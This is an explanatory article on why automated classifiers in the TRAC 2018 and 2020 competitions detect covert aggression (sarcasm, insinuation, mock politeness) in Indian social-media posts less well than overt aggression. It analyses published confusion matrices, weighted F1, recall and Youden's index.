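# Covert aggression in social-media text: why automated detectors miss it and what their errors show

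## What is covert aggression, and how is its detection measured?

Covert aggression is verbal hostility expressed indirectly, for example through sarcasm, mock politeness, a rhetorical question or an insinuation. Researchers who build software to find hostile social-media posts classify each post as covertly aggressive (CAG), overtly aggressive (OAG) or non-aggressive (NAG). A post is overtly aggressive if its hostility is visible in its words or sentence structure, as in an insult or a threat. It is non-aggressive if the people who labelled it found no attack.

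The detectors are text classifiers, programs that learn from several thousand posts labeled by people and then predict labels for new posts. Much of the published work on sorting posts into overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive and non-aggressive classes comes from the Workshop on Trolling, Aggression and Cyberbullying (TRAC), which ran public competitions on the task in 2018 and 2020. Classifiers usually did worst on the covert class. Their measured performance depends on what the annotators counted as covert, how many covert posts the test data contain, and which score is used.

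### Overt and covert aggression

The three labels come from a corpus of Indian social-media posts. For *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data*, Kumar, Reganti and colleagues (2018) gathered about 18,000 tweets and 21,000 Facebook comments, many of them code-mixed, meaning the writer switches between Hindi and English. They chose sources where they expected quarrels: the Facebook pages of news channels, political parties and student groups, and Twitter hashtags about a beef ban, election results and cricket matches between India and Pakistan. They define verbal aggression as linguistic behaviour intended to damage the target's social identity and lower their status.

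They define aggression as overt when the writer expresses it through words or lexical features that count as aggressive, or through certain syntactic structures. All other aggression is covert. They describe covert aggression as an indirect attack, often wrapped in conventional polite forms that the writer does not mean, and they include many cases of satire and many rhetorical questions. Their example is a comment in romanised Hindi meaning "can an anti-national get bail?" Literally, this is a question about criminal procedure. The attack is in the noun "anti-national", which presupposes that the person seeking bail has betrayed the country. A reader has to know which case the thread is about to identify that person.

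Their overt example is not entirely clear-cut, because it is also sarcastic. It mocks a man named Kanhaiya because his "gang" contested 31 seats in a Delhi municipal election and won a total of 51 votes, and it ends by calling the result amazing. It seems to count as overt because the Hindi original opens with "abe", a rude way of saying "hey, you". So sarcasm alone does not make a comment covert, since the comment must also lack an openly hostile form.

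The same project later restated the definitions for a corpus in Meitei, Bangla, Hindi and Indian English. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (Kumar, Nandi and colleagues, 2021) lists commands, directives and curse words among the marks of overt aggression and gives more examples of covert aggression. In one, a commenter asks a student when he will finish his PhD and how many more years he will draw a scholarship "out of our tax". In another, a commenter tells a "son" that he needs to return home because he has become a little too educated.

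They also state that the labels record how a writer expresses aggression, not how intense it is. Annotators mark intensity with separate tags (physical threat, sexual threat, non-threatening aggression, cursing), which they may attach to both covert and overt comments. A veiled threat of violence could therefore be both covert and severe. The shared-task papers describe three "levels" of aggression, so readers can easily mistake the covert class for a mild version of the overt one.

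Because the covert class is a remainder, it contains quite different kinds of posts, and people who used the data have described it differently. Safi Samghabadi, Mave and colleagues (2018), in *RiTUAL-UH at TRAC 2018 Shared Task*, paraphrase it as an indirect attack that uses polite expressions in most cases. *Hater-O-Genius Aggression Classification using Capsule Networks* (2021) describes it as indirect harm through satire and sarcasm. Neither paraphrase fits every covert post very well. A sample comment in Modha and Majumder (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Text Representation Schemes on Multilingual Social Web*, recalls the thousands who died for the country's freedom and then asks whether the common man can't put up with a little trouble standing in queues. It belongs in the class because it uses a rhetorical question to shame people who complain, but it is not especially polite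 and is hardly satire.

The original tagset went well beyond the three labels. For an aggressive comment the annotators also recorded a role in the conversation (attack, defend or abet) and one or more of ten effects:

- physical threat
- sexual aggression
- gendered, racial, communal (that is, religious), casteist, political or geographical aggression
- general non-threatening aggression
- cursing or abuse

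Kumar and colleagues allowed several effects per comment only after annotators agreed too little in a first trial. The competitions dropped roles and effects and kept the top-level labels. Annotators had to mark a comment as non-aggressive if they did not understand its language, so some comments may be in the non-aggressive class only for that reason.

### Why swearing is a poor guide

Abuse and aggression often occur together, but Kumar and colleagues insist in the corpus paper that neither entails the other. Friends swear at each other in banter and mock each other to show closeness, so abusive words can appear without aggression. Most of the paper's examples of aggression, meanwhile, contain no abuse. A filter that looks for swear words will therefore flag the banter and miss the question about bail.

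They similarly distinguish aggression from sentiment. A writer can express positive sentiment aggressively, or negative sentiment without aggression, as in a complaint about a late train. In their account, sentiment analysis tries to infer a psychological state from language, whereas aggression analysis examines only the language use and leaves intention aside. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because their general definition of verbal aggression mentions the speaker's intention, and judging a polite phrase insincere requires guessing what its writer meant. The tension hardly matters for overt posts, where the hostile words are on the page, but identifying covert aggression depends mostly on that guess.

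### Relational aggression and implicit hate speech

Covert aggression is different from what psychologists call "indirect" or "relational" aggression, which is harm done by manipulating someone's relationships or social standing, for example by spreading gossip, shutting a classmate out of a group or withdrawing friendship. Most research on relational aggression, in which the psychologist Nicki R. Crick was a pioneer, concerns children and adolescents. Relational aggression can be overt. If a pupil writes "we don't want you in our group any more", an annotator could reasonably label the message overt because it attacks a relationship in plain words. Covert aggression, such as a sarcastic comment under a minister's Facebook post, need not target relationships. Some relational aggression, such as not inviting someone, leaves no text, so a classifier that reads single comments can't detect it.

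Implicit hate speech is an indirect attack on a protected group, such as a race or religion. Covert aggression overlaps with it but may also target an individual, a party or an institution. This difference is large in the Indian corpus, where Kumar and colleagues found that political aggression made up most of the material on both platforms, since definitions of hate speech do not usually count party supporters as a protected group.

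Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Understanding Abuse* that the many tasks in this field, such as detecting hate speech, cyberbullying and trolling, differ mainly along two axes. One runs from abuse of a specific individual or entity to abuse of a generalised group, and the other runs from explicit to implicit abuse. Explicit abuse, such as a racial slur, is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive. Implicit abuse is not immediately apparent, because ambiguous terms, sarcasm or the absence of profanity obscure it. They compare this contrast to the one between a term's literal meaning (denotation) and its social and cultural associations (connotation).

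Crossing the axes gives four cells. "Go kill yourself" is directed and explicit. Calling a beauty-pageant contestant's intelligence "breathtaking" after a poor answer is directed and implicit. A racial slur against a whole population is generalised and explicit. The generalised and implicit cell includes remarks such as "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns", where the reader has to infer who "them" refers to. It also includes code words such as "skypes", which users of some forums wrote in place of a slur for Jews. To catch it, a list of forbidden words would have to include the name of a video-calling service. Implicit hate speech belongs mainly in this last cell, while covert aggression covers both implicit cells.

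In *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media*, the TRAC organisers Kumar, Ojha and colleagues (2018) call their overt and covert classes "largely similar" to the explicit and implicit ones. They rejected the distinction between attacks on individuals and attacks on groups because many comments did both, attacking a person as a member of a group or blaming the group for what the person had done. Instead, they sorted targets by the basis of the attack, such as gender, religion or caste. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) keeps the explicit/implicit distinction under the name "directness", and gives "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" as an implicit example. Results on implicit abuse are therefore relevant to covert aggression, but a dataset of implicit hate speech leaves out the attacks on politicians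 and parties that are common in the TRAC data.

### The two TRAC competitions

A shared task is a competition in which organisers release labelled data, teams train classifiers on it, and the organisers score each team's predictions on a test set with hidden labels. For TRAC 2018, the organisers drew on the Indian corpus and released 12,000 Facebook comments for training and about 3,000 for development (the data on which teams tune their systems) in each of English and Hindi. About six weeks later, they released two test sets per language, one from Facebook and a surprise set from Twitter. They used the surprise set to check whether a classifier trained on one platform would work on another. In the full corpus, Kumar and colleagues found that people were more openly aggressive on Facebook and more covertly aggressive on Twitter. About 130 teams registered and 30 submitted predictions.

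The Hindi data were hard to process for reasons unrelated to aggression. Safi Samghabadi and colleagues found that only 26% of the training comments used the Devanagari script, while the rest used Roman letters, and that about 60% of the training comments mixed Hindi with English.

For TRAC 2020, the organisers moved to YouTube and added Bangla. Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2020) describe the corpus in *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression*. They chose videos that generally had at least 100 to 150 comments, on subjects likely to attract misogyny: women's fashion and fitness, violent crime involving women, celebrity gossip, and current politics. They kept the three aggression labels from 2018 and added a second label for gendered content, which became a separate sub-task. *GENDIS* (2026), which introduces a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya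 and Nigeria, still cites the corpus as earlier work, along with an Italian study of comments on femicide in which implicit misogyny was the hardest category to classify.

The class counts differ sharply between the competitions and even between the training and test data of one competition.

| Data | NAG | CAG | OAG | Covert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 English, training | 5,052 | 4,240 | 2,708 | 35.3% |
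| 2018 English, development | 1,233 | 1,057 | 711 | 35.2% |
| 2018 English, Facebook test | 630 | 142 | 144 | 15.5% |
| 2018 English, Twitter test | 483 | 413 | 361 | 32.9% |
| 2018 Hindi, training | 2,275 | 4,869 | 4,856 | 40.6% |
| 2018 Hindi, development | 538 | 1,246 | 1,217 | 41.5% |
| 2018 Hindi, Facebook test | 195 | 413 | 362 | 42.6% |
| 2018 Hindi, Twitter test | 354 | 381 | 459 | 31.9% |
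| 2020 English, training and development | 4,211 | 570 | 548 | 10.7% |
| 2020 English, test | 690 | 224 | 286 | 18.7% |
| 2020 Hindi, training and development | 2,823 | 1,040 | 1,118 | 20.9% |
| 2020 Hindi, test | 316 | 215 | 669 | 17.9% |
| 2020 Bangla, training and development | 2,600 | 1,116 | 1,067 | 23.3% |
| 2020 Bangla, test | 789 | 169 | 242 | 14.1% |

The 2018 training and development counts come from Modha and Majumder. They report the English training data as 42% non-aggressive, 35% covert and 23% overt, while Aroyehun and Gelbukh's *Aggression Detection in Social Media* (2018) gives approximate shares of 42%, 34% and 24%. The English test counts come from *A Unified System for Aggression Identification in English Code-Mixed and Uni-Lingual Texts* (2020). The Hindi test counts are the row totals of the confusion matrices for Risch and Krestel's entry, published in *Aggression Identification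 Using Deep Learning and Data Augmentation*. The 2020 counts come from the organisers' overview, *Evaluating Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2020). Its English total of 5,329 comments combines 4,263 for training and 1,066 for development, according to *Exploring Data Augmentation Methods on Social Media Corpora* (2023).

In the 2018 English training data, covert comments outnumber overt ones by more than three to two, so a shortage of covert examples cannot by itself explain why that year's classifiers handled the covert class worse than the overt one. A shortage is a possible explanation in the 2020 English data, where only 570 of the 5,329 comments are covert, though overt comments are just as scarce. One in three English comments in the 2018 training data is covert, compared with fewer than one in six in that year's Facebook test set, so a classifier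 trained on this data may well label too many of the test comments covert.

### Confusion matrices and scores

A confusion matrix shows how many items from each true class the classifier put in each predicted class. The one below is invented and covers 200 posts.

| True class | Predicted OAG | Predicted CAG | Predicted NAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAG | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| CAG | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
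| NAG | 10 | 5 | 105 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 130 | 200 |

The covert row shows how the classifier labelled the 40 covert posts. It labelled ten correctly and 20 as non-aggressive, which are misses. It labelled the other ten as overtly aggressive, which are level errors, because it detected aggression but assigned the wrong kind. A level error matters little to a moderator who reviews every post labelled aggressive, because the post still reaches the queue, while a missed post stays online without review.

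Three scores describe how the classifier does on a single class. Let TP (true positives) be the posts of that class that received its label, FN (false negatives) the posts of that class that received another label, and FP (false positives) the posts of other classes that wrongly received its label. Then:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

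Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds. Covert recall here is 10/40, or 0.25, and would be the same whether the 30 errors were all misses or all level errors. Precision is the share of posts given a label that belong to that class. Of the 20 posts labelled covert, 10 are covert, so precision is 0.50. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.33. It stays close to the lower of the two, so good precision alone cannot produce a high F1.

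Two classifiers with opposite faults can still have the same F1. Suppose a second classifier labels all 200 posts covert, which makes it useless. Its covert recall is 1.00 and its precision is 40/200, or 0.20, so its covert F1 is 0.33, the same as the first classifier's.

Unlike recall, precision also depends on the mix of posts in the test set. If the test set held 240 non-aggressive posts and the first classifier mislabelled them at the same rate as before, ten of them would receive the covert label instead of five. Covert precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.40, while covert recall would stay at 0.25. Recall is therefore safer to compare between the Facebook and Twitter test sets, provided one checks that a classifier did not raise its recall by overusing the covert label.

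To rank teams, the organisers needed one number for all three classes. There are two common ways to average, where n is the number of test posts whose true class is the one in question and N is the number of all test posts:

- macro F1 = (F1 of OAG + F1 of CAG + F1 of NAG) / 3
- weighted F1 = the sum, over the three classes, of (n / N) × F1

In the example, the class scores are 0.67 for overt, 0.33 for covert and 0.84 for non-aggressive posts. Macro F1 is their unweighted average, 0.61. Weighted F1 is (40 × 0.67 + 40 × 0.33 + 120 × 0.84) / 200, or 0.70, which is higher because the easiest class is also the largest. Both competitions ranked teams by weighted F1. Aroyehun and Gelbukh call the official score "weighted macro-F1", but Risch and Krestel define it as counting each class in proportion to its share of the test set, which is weighted F1.

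The choice of average matters for the covert class. In the 2018 English Facebook test set, covert comments carry 15.5% of the weight in weighted F1 and non-aggressive ones 68.8%. A program that labelled every comment non-aggressive would find no aggression, but its weighted F1, calculated from the class counts, would be 0.56, compared with 0.64 for the winning system. Its macro F1 would be 0.27. The same program would have a weighted F1 of only 0.21 on the 2018 English Twitter set and 0.42 on the 2020 English set. A weighted F1 therefore means little without the test set's class counts, and only a nearly perfect one guarantees that a classifier finds covert aggression.

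## What do the confusion matrices show?

Aroyehun and Gelbukh won the English Facebook track of TRAC 2018 with a weighted F1 of 0.6425. They and several other teams published their confusion matrices, so readers can calculate the scores for each class. The covert class always has the lowest F1 on the English test sets, though not always the lowest recall, but it has the highest F1 and recall on the Hindi Facebook comments.

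### The winning system on English Facebook

The winning classifier sorted the 916 test comments as follows.

| True class | Predicted OAG | Predicted CAG | Predicted NAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAG | 80 | 28 | 36 | 144 |
| CAG | 20 | 64 | 58 | 142 |
| NAG | 64 | 142 | 424 | 630 |
| Total | 164 | 234 | 518 | 916 |

The classifier found 64 of the 142 covert comments, a covert recall of 45%. It labelled 58 of the others non-aggressive (misses) and 20 overt (level errors). It used the covert label 234 times, so its covert precision was 27%. Of the 170 false covert labels, 142 went to harmless comments (by coincidence, also the number of covert comments in the test set). Aroyehun and Gelbukh note that this was the classifier's most frequent error in absolute terms, but that the covert class was the most difficult in relative terms.

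| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 | Share of test set | Contribution to weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAG | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 15.7% | 0.082 |
| CAG | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 15.5% | 0.053 |
| NAG | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.8% | 0.508 |

Weighting each F1 by the size of its class reproduces the published score:

(144 × 0.5195 + 142 × 0.3404 + 630 × 0.7387) / 916 = 0.6425

The non-aggressive class accounts for 79% of the weighted F1 and the covert class for 8%. If the covert F1 had been zero and the other two unchanged, the weighted F1 would still have been 0.59, about the score of the twelfth-place entry.

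The 45% recall is based on only 142 covert comments, so its 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Covert precision is low in large part because non-aggressive comments outnumber covert ones by more than four to one in the test set. If the set had the same mix as the English Twitter set, where a third of the posts are covert, and the classifier made each kind of error at the same rate, covert precision would be 51% instead of 27%, and covert F1 would be 0.48 instead of 0.34. The overt and non-aggressive F1 scores would be 0.60 and 0.61, so the covert class would still be the worst, but by a smaller margin.

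### A lower score, but more covert comments found

Risch and Krestel came sixth on the same comments with a weighted F1 of 0.6011, and Safi Samghabadi and colleagues came twelfth with 0.5921. Each cell in the table below gives the numbers of comments the classifier labelled overt, covert and non-aggressive, in that order.

| True class | Aroyehun and Gelbukh | Risch and Krestel | Safi Samghabadi and colleagues |
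|---|---|---|---|
| OAG (144) | 80 / 28 / 36 | 80 / 48 / 16 | 83 / 42 / 19 |
| CAG (142) | 20 / 64 / 58 | 20 / 89 / 33 | 28 / 79 / 35 |
| NAG (630) | 64 / 142 / 424 | 65 / 219 / 346 | 75 / 210 / 345 |

Both lower-ranked systems found more covert comments than the winner. Covert recall was 63% for Risch and Krestel and 56% for Safi Samghabadi and colleagues.

The winner's system and Risch and Krestel's are unusually easy to compare because they did almost equally well on overt comments. Each found 80 of the 144, and each labelled 20 covert comments overt. Risch and Krestel's system found 25 more covert comments at nearly the same precision (25% against the winner's 27%), so its covert F1 was slightly higher, at 0.36. But it labelled only 346 non-aggressive comments correctly, compared with the winner's 424. Its lower score on that class lowered its weighted F1 by 0.044 relative to the winner's,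 while its higher covert score raised it by only 0.003.

A moderator might still prefer the sixth-place classifier, by Risch and Krestel, to the winner. Suppose a platform sends every comment labelled overt or covert to a human reviewer. The winning classifier would flag 398 comments, of which 192 are aggressive. Risch and Krestel's would flag 521, of which 237 are aggressive. The reviewer would see 45 more aggressive comments, 25 of them covert, but would also have to read 78 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the reviewer's time and the harm done by a missed comment, which weighted F1 does not take into account.

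Part of the higher recall comes from using the covert label more often. Risch and Krestel gave it to 39% of the comments and Safi Samghabadi and colleagues to 36%, while the winner gave it to 26%. Only 15.5% of the comments were covert, but the first two rates are close to the 35% share of covert comments in the training data.

Risch and Krestel write that their classifier works equally well for all three classes in the Twitter matrix, but they evidently meant the Facebook matrix. Recall on Facebook was 56% for overt, 63% for covert and 55% for non-aggressive comments, while on Twitter it was 64%, 38% and 79%.

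Other published systems show the same mismatch between weighted F1 and covert recall. The competition's proceedings, *First Workshop on Trolling, Aggression and Cyberbullying* (2018), from the computational linguistics conference COLING, contain more English Facebook matrices, including those of Raiyani and colleagues, Roy and colleagues, Nikhil and colleagues, and Galery and Charitos. In *Investigating Deep Learning Approaches for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Kapil, Ekbal and Das (2020) tried 13 neural models on the data and printed the matrix of the model with the highest weighted F1 on each test set. Because they picked that model after seeing its test scores, their result isn't strictly comparable with the blind entries of 2018. All the figures below can be calculated from the matrices.

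| System | Weighted F1 | Covert recall | Covert precision | Non-aggressive recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyehun and Gelbukh | 0.64 | 45% | 27% | 67% |
| Kapil and colleagues | 0.63 | 35% | 22% | 68% |
| Risch and Krestel | 0.60 | 63% | 25% | 55% |
| Safi Samghabadi and colleagues | 0.59 | 56% | 24% | 55% |
| Raiyani and colleagues | 0.58 | 47% | 23% | 55% |
| Nikhil and colleagues | 0.57 | 51% | 23% | 56% |
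| Galery and Charitos | 0.53 | 48% | 21% | 48% |
| Roy and colleagues | 0.52 | 62% | 22% | 43% |

The two systems with the highest weighted F1 have the lowest covert recall, and the system with the lowest weighted F1 has almost the highest covert recall. Weighted F1 tracks non-aggressive recall much more closely than it tracks covert recall. All eight systems have low precision on covert aggression, and at least 72% of the comments each one labelled covert were labelled wrongly.

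### Misses and level errors on English Twitter

For the 1,257 tweets of the English surprise set, the cells again list overt, covert and non-aggressive predictions.

| True class | Aroyehun and Gelbukh | Risch and Krestel | Safi Samghabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAG (361) | 269 / 74 / 18 | 230 / 90 / 41 | 244 / 74 / 43 |
| CAG (413) | 203 / 103 / 107 | 135 / 155 / 123 | 150 / 131 / 132 |
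| NAG (483) | 24 / 55 / 404 | 10 / 93 / 380 | 26 / 105 / 352 |

Covert recall was 25%, 38% and 32%. Assigning the three labels at random with equal probability would be expected to give 33%. Risch and Krestel describe their result on covert tweets as only slightly better than a random baseline, and the other two teams scored below that baseline. Overt recall was between 64% and 75%.

The figures drop steeply from Facebook to Twitter. Risch and Krestel went from 63% to 38% and Safi Samghabadi and colleagues from 56% to 32%, each using the same system on both test sets. Aroyehun and Gelbukh submitted a different model for Twitter, so their fall from 45% to 25% could be due to the change of platform, the change of classifier, or both.

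Aroyehun and Gelbukh's classifier had a covert recall of 25%, but it gave 74% of the covert tweets some aggressive label. It labelled 203 of the 413 covert tweets overt and 107 non-aggressive, so about two thirds of its covert errors were errors in the level of aggression. The share of covert tweets labelled aggressive was 70% for Risch and Krestel and 68% for Safi Samghabadi and colleagues.

Aroyehun and Gelbukh's system ranked last on covert tweets because it had trouble telling covert aggression from overt. It would have ranked first if the task had been only to separate aggressive from non-aggressive tweets, since it labelled the fewest covert tweets non-aggressive. It also raised the fewest false alarms. It gave an aggressive label to 16% of the non-aggressive tweets, compared with 21% for Risch and Krestel's system and 27% for Safi Samghabadi and colleagues'.

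On Facebook, by contrast, most of each system's covert errors were misses: 58 of 78 for the winner, 33 of 53 for Risch and Krestel, and 35 of 63 for Safi Samghabadi and colleagues.

The detectors rarely missed overt tweets. Aroyehun and Gelbukh missed 18 of 361 (5%), compared with 26% of the covert ones. The other two teams missed 11% and 12% of the overt tweets and 30% and 32% of the covert ones. Even on a test set where most errors on covert tweets were level errors, a covert tweet was two and a half to five times as likely as an overt one to be missed.

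Covert recall counted somewhat more toward weighted F1 on this test set because 33% of its tweets are covert, twice the share on Facebook. The scores were 0.5920 for Aroyehun and Gelbukh, 0.5995 for Risch and Krestel and 0.5663 for Safi Samghabadi and colleagues, and all three match the scores calculated from the matrices. Risch and Krestel did worse on non-aggressive tweets than Aroyehun and Gelbukh, the Facebook winners, but finished ahead of them because of a higher covert F1 (0.41 against 0.32). The lead was less than 0.01, even though Risch and Krestel's system identified one and a half times as many covert tweets.

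Raiyani and colleagues won this track in 2018 with a score of 0.6009. According to their confusion matrix in the COLING proceedings, their system correctly labelled 169 of the 413 covert tweets (41%), but labelled 143 as overt and 101 as non-aggressive. Its covert F1 was 0.41, below the 0.49 a program would get by labelling every tweet covert, which suggests that the system had learned little about this class.

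### The counterexample: Hindi Facebook

Aroyehun and Gelbukh did not compete in Hindi. The other two teams' Hindi matrices look quite different from the English ones, at least on Facebook.

| Test set | True class | Risch and Krestel | Safi Samghabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | OAG (362) | 188 / 168 / 6 | 199 / 155 / 8 |
| Facebook | CAG (413) | 59 / 338 / 16 | 69 / 313 / 31 |
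| Facebook | NAG (195) | 22 / 80 / 93 | 25 / 54 / 116 |
| Twitter | OAG (459) | 113 / 87 / 259 | 177 / 134 / 148 |
| Twitter | CAG (381) | 33 / 79 / 269 | 50 / 155 / 176 |
| Twitter | NAG (354) | 14 / 27 / 313 | 23 / 78 / 253 |

Risch and Krestel found 338 of the 413 covert Facebook comments, a recall of 82%. Their recall was 52% for overt comments and 48% for non-aggressive ones. Safi Samghabadi and colleagues, who won the track, had a recall of 76% for covert comments, 55% for overt ones and 59% for non-aggressive ones. Both teams labelled few covert comments as non-aggressive, 16 in one case and 31 in the other.

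The result also holds when precision is considered. Precision for the covert class was 58% for Risch and Krestel and 60% for Safi Samghabadi and colleagues, and covert F1 was the highest of the three classes in both matrices.

| Class | F1, Risch and Krestel | F1, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OAG | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| CAG | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NAG | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The weighted averages come to 0.6311 and 0.6451, as published. (The abstract of Safi Samghabadi and colleagues gives 0.6292, the score of their second system, but the matrix is from their first.) Two other teams with Hindi matrices in the COLING proceedings got the same result. The covert class had the highest recall and F1 in both cases, with recall of 66% for Raiyani and colleagues and 77% for Roy and colleagues.

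The classifiers overused the covert label. Risch and Krestel's classifier gave it to 586 of the 970 comments (60%), and Safi Samghabadi and colleagues' gave it to 54%, though only 43% of the comments were covert. They labeled nearly half of the 362 overt comments as covert (168 and 155, respectively). They also labeled 102 and 79 of the 195 non-aggressive comments as aggressive.

One way to correct for generous labelling is to subtract, from a class's recall, the share of all other comments that wrongly received its label. Statisticians call the result Youden's index:

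Youden's index = TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN)

True negatives (TN) are posts from other classes that did not receive the label. The index is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that labels every comment covert (1 − 1). It is also 0, on average, for one that labels a random third of the comments covert (1/3 − 1/3).

Risch and Krestel's classifier labelled 82% of the covert comments and 45% of the others as covert, so its index for the covert class is 0.37. The index is 0.39 for the overt class and 0.45 for the non-aggressive class. For Safi Samghabadi and colleagues, the values are 0.38, 0.40 and 0.54 in the same order. The covert class again has the lowest index, but the gap to the overt class is too small to mean much in a test set of this size. The high covert recall on Hindi Facebook meant that the classifiers missed few covert comments, but it does not show that they had become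 especially good at recognising covert aggression.

The high recall did not carry over to Hindi tweets either. Covert recall for Risch and Krestel fell from 82% on Facebook to 21% on Twitter, where they labelled 841 of the 1,194 tweets non-aggressive, although only 354 were. They gave that label to 71% of the covert tweets but also to 56% of the overt ones, so they failed to detect aggression in general. Safi Samghabadi and colleagues did better, with a covert recall of 41%, slightly above their overt recall of 39%. Kumar and colleagues report that any team's best weighted F1 on this test set was 0.50, compared with 0.64 on Hindi Facebook.

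The Hindi Facebook test set has nearly the same share of covert comments as its training data (43% and 41%), whereas the share in the English Facebook test set is less than half that in its training data. A similar share may not be enough for classifiers to handle covert aggression well, because covert recall was poor on English Twitter, where 33% of tweets are covert, close to the 35% in training. But those tweets also came from a different platform than the training data, which could explain the poor recall.

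### Cross-validation on English Facebook comments

Testing on English comments from the training corpus removes both differences, because the platform and class mix are then the same in training and testing. Kapil and colleagues did this with five-fold cross-validation on the 15,001 comments of the English training and development data. They divided the comments into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated the procedure until each part had served once as the test set. The matrix below comes from the model with the highest weighted F1 in that test, 0.5872.

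| True class | Predicted OAG | Predicted CAG | Predicted NAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAG | 1,601 | 1,285 | 533 | 3,419 |
| CAG | 921 | 2,842 | 1,534 | 5,297 |
| NAG | 371 | 1,531 | 4,383 | 6,285 |
| Total | 2,893 | 5,658 | 6,450 | 15,001 |

Recall was 54% for the covert class and 47% for the overt class, so overt aggression was harder to find here. The overt class also had a slightly lower F1 (0.51 against 0.52). Each class had thousands of comments, so the difference in recall is unlikely to be due to chance.

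However, the model made different kinds of errors on the two aggressive classes. Most of its errors on overt comments were in the level of aggression, with 38% of the comments labelled covert and 16% labelled non-aggressive. Most of its errors on covert comments were misses, with 29% labelled non-aggressive and 17% labelled overt. If any aggressive label counts as a detection, the model detected 84% of the overt comments and 71% of the covert ones. Youden's index was also lowest for the covert class, at 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the overt class and 0.46 for the non-aggressive class.

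These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. Aroyehun and Gelbukh noticed that the training data contain duplicate posts under different identifiers. In cross-validation, one copy can end up in the training set and the other in the test set, so the model is tested on a post it was trained on. Kapil and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates.

The same researchers got much worse results for covert aggression on the official test sets, with a recall of 35% on Facebook and 39% on Twitter. They used different models on those sets, so the change of data may explain only part of the drop.

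### Where the covert class is hardest and where it is not

The three main teams, the four other competing teams compared above, and Kapil and colleagues together provide 23 matrices for the four TRAC 2018 test sets. Whether covert aggression is the hardest class depends on the measure.

| In how many matrices does the covert class have ... | English Facebook (8) | English Twitter (7) | Hindi Facebook (4) | Hindi Twitter (4) |
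|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lowest recall? | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| the lowest F1? | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| the lowest Youden's index? | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| a higher miss rate than the overt class? | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The covert class has the lowest recall in only 12 of the 23 matrices, and in two of those the margin is a fraction of a percentage point. It has the lowest F1 in all 15 English matrices but in none of the Hindi Facebook ones. It has the lowest Youden's index in 22 of the 23. The exception is the Hindi Twitter matrix from Roy and colleagues, whose classifier did barely better than chance on both aggressive classes.

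The 23 matrices are not independent, because the systems in each language learned from the same training data and were tested on the same posts. Any peculiarity of a test set therefore affects every matrix based on it. The matrices also include only seven of the 30 competing teams that submitted predictions, and teams with poor results may have been less inclined to publish.

The most consistent difference is in the miss rates. The table below shows the share of covert posts that each system assigned to each label, and the share of overt posts it missed. The covert shares in some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

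| Test set and system | Covert, labelled covert | Covert, labelled overt | Covert, missed | Overt, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Facebook, Aroyehun and Gelbukh | 45% | 14% | 41% | 25% |
| English Facebook, Risch and Krestel | 63% | 14% | 23% | 11% |
| English Facebook, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues | 56% | 20% | 25% | 13% |
| English Twitter, Aroyehun and Gelbukh | 25% | 49% | 26% | 5% |
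| English Twitter, Risch and Krestel | 38% | 33% | 30% | 11% |
| English Twitter, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues | 32% | 36% | 32% | 12% |
| Hindi Facebook, Risch and Krestel | 82% | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| Hindi Facebook, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues | 76% | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| Hindi Twitter, Risch and Krestel | 21% | 9% | 71% | 56% |
| Hindi Twitter, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues | 41% | 13% | 46% | 32% |

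In all 23 matrices, and in the cross-validated one, the classifier missed a larger share of the covert posts than of the overt ones. A moderator who reviewed only the posts it labelled aggressive would therefore have overlooked proportionally more covert attacks. This was true even on Hindi Facebook, where covert recall was highest. The gap ranges from two percentage points, for Risch and Krestel on Hindi Facebook, to 28, for Roy and colleagues on English Twitter. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. On English Facebook, for instance, Roy and colleagues' classifier missed 25 of 142 covert comments and 19 of 144 overt ones.

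## Why do sarcasm, politeness and veiled insults get past a classifier?

Classifiers miss covert posts more often than overt ones partly because they learn which features of a text tend to go with each label, and hostile words are a very useful feature. Sarcasm, insincere politeness and insinuation mostly use ordinary words, and readers recognise the attack from what they know about the people and events involved.

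### How word counts become a score

The system with which Safi Samghabadi and colleagues won the Hindi Facebook track in 2018 is simple enough to follow by hand. It labels a comment in four steps:

1. It splits the comment into features, namely single words and runs of three to five characters. The character runs help with variant spellings. For example, "kut" occurs in "kutta" and "kutte", two forms of the Hindi word for dog, which is a common insult.
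2. It gives each feature a value that is high if the feature is frequent in the comment but rare in the training data. In its simplest form, this value is tf × log(N / df), where tf is the number of times the feature occurs in the comment, N is the number of training comments and df is the number of training comments that contain the feature.
3. Three separate classifiers, one for each class, multiply each value x by a learned weight w and add the results to a constant b, so that score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Each then converts its score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).
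4. The comment receives the label with the highest probability.

During training, the program adjusts the weights and constants until the probabilities fit the labelled comments as well as possible. A word that occurs mainly in overt comments gets a large positive weight in the overt classifier, while a word about equally common in all three classes gets a weight near zero in each classifier.

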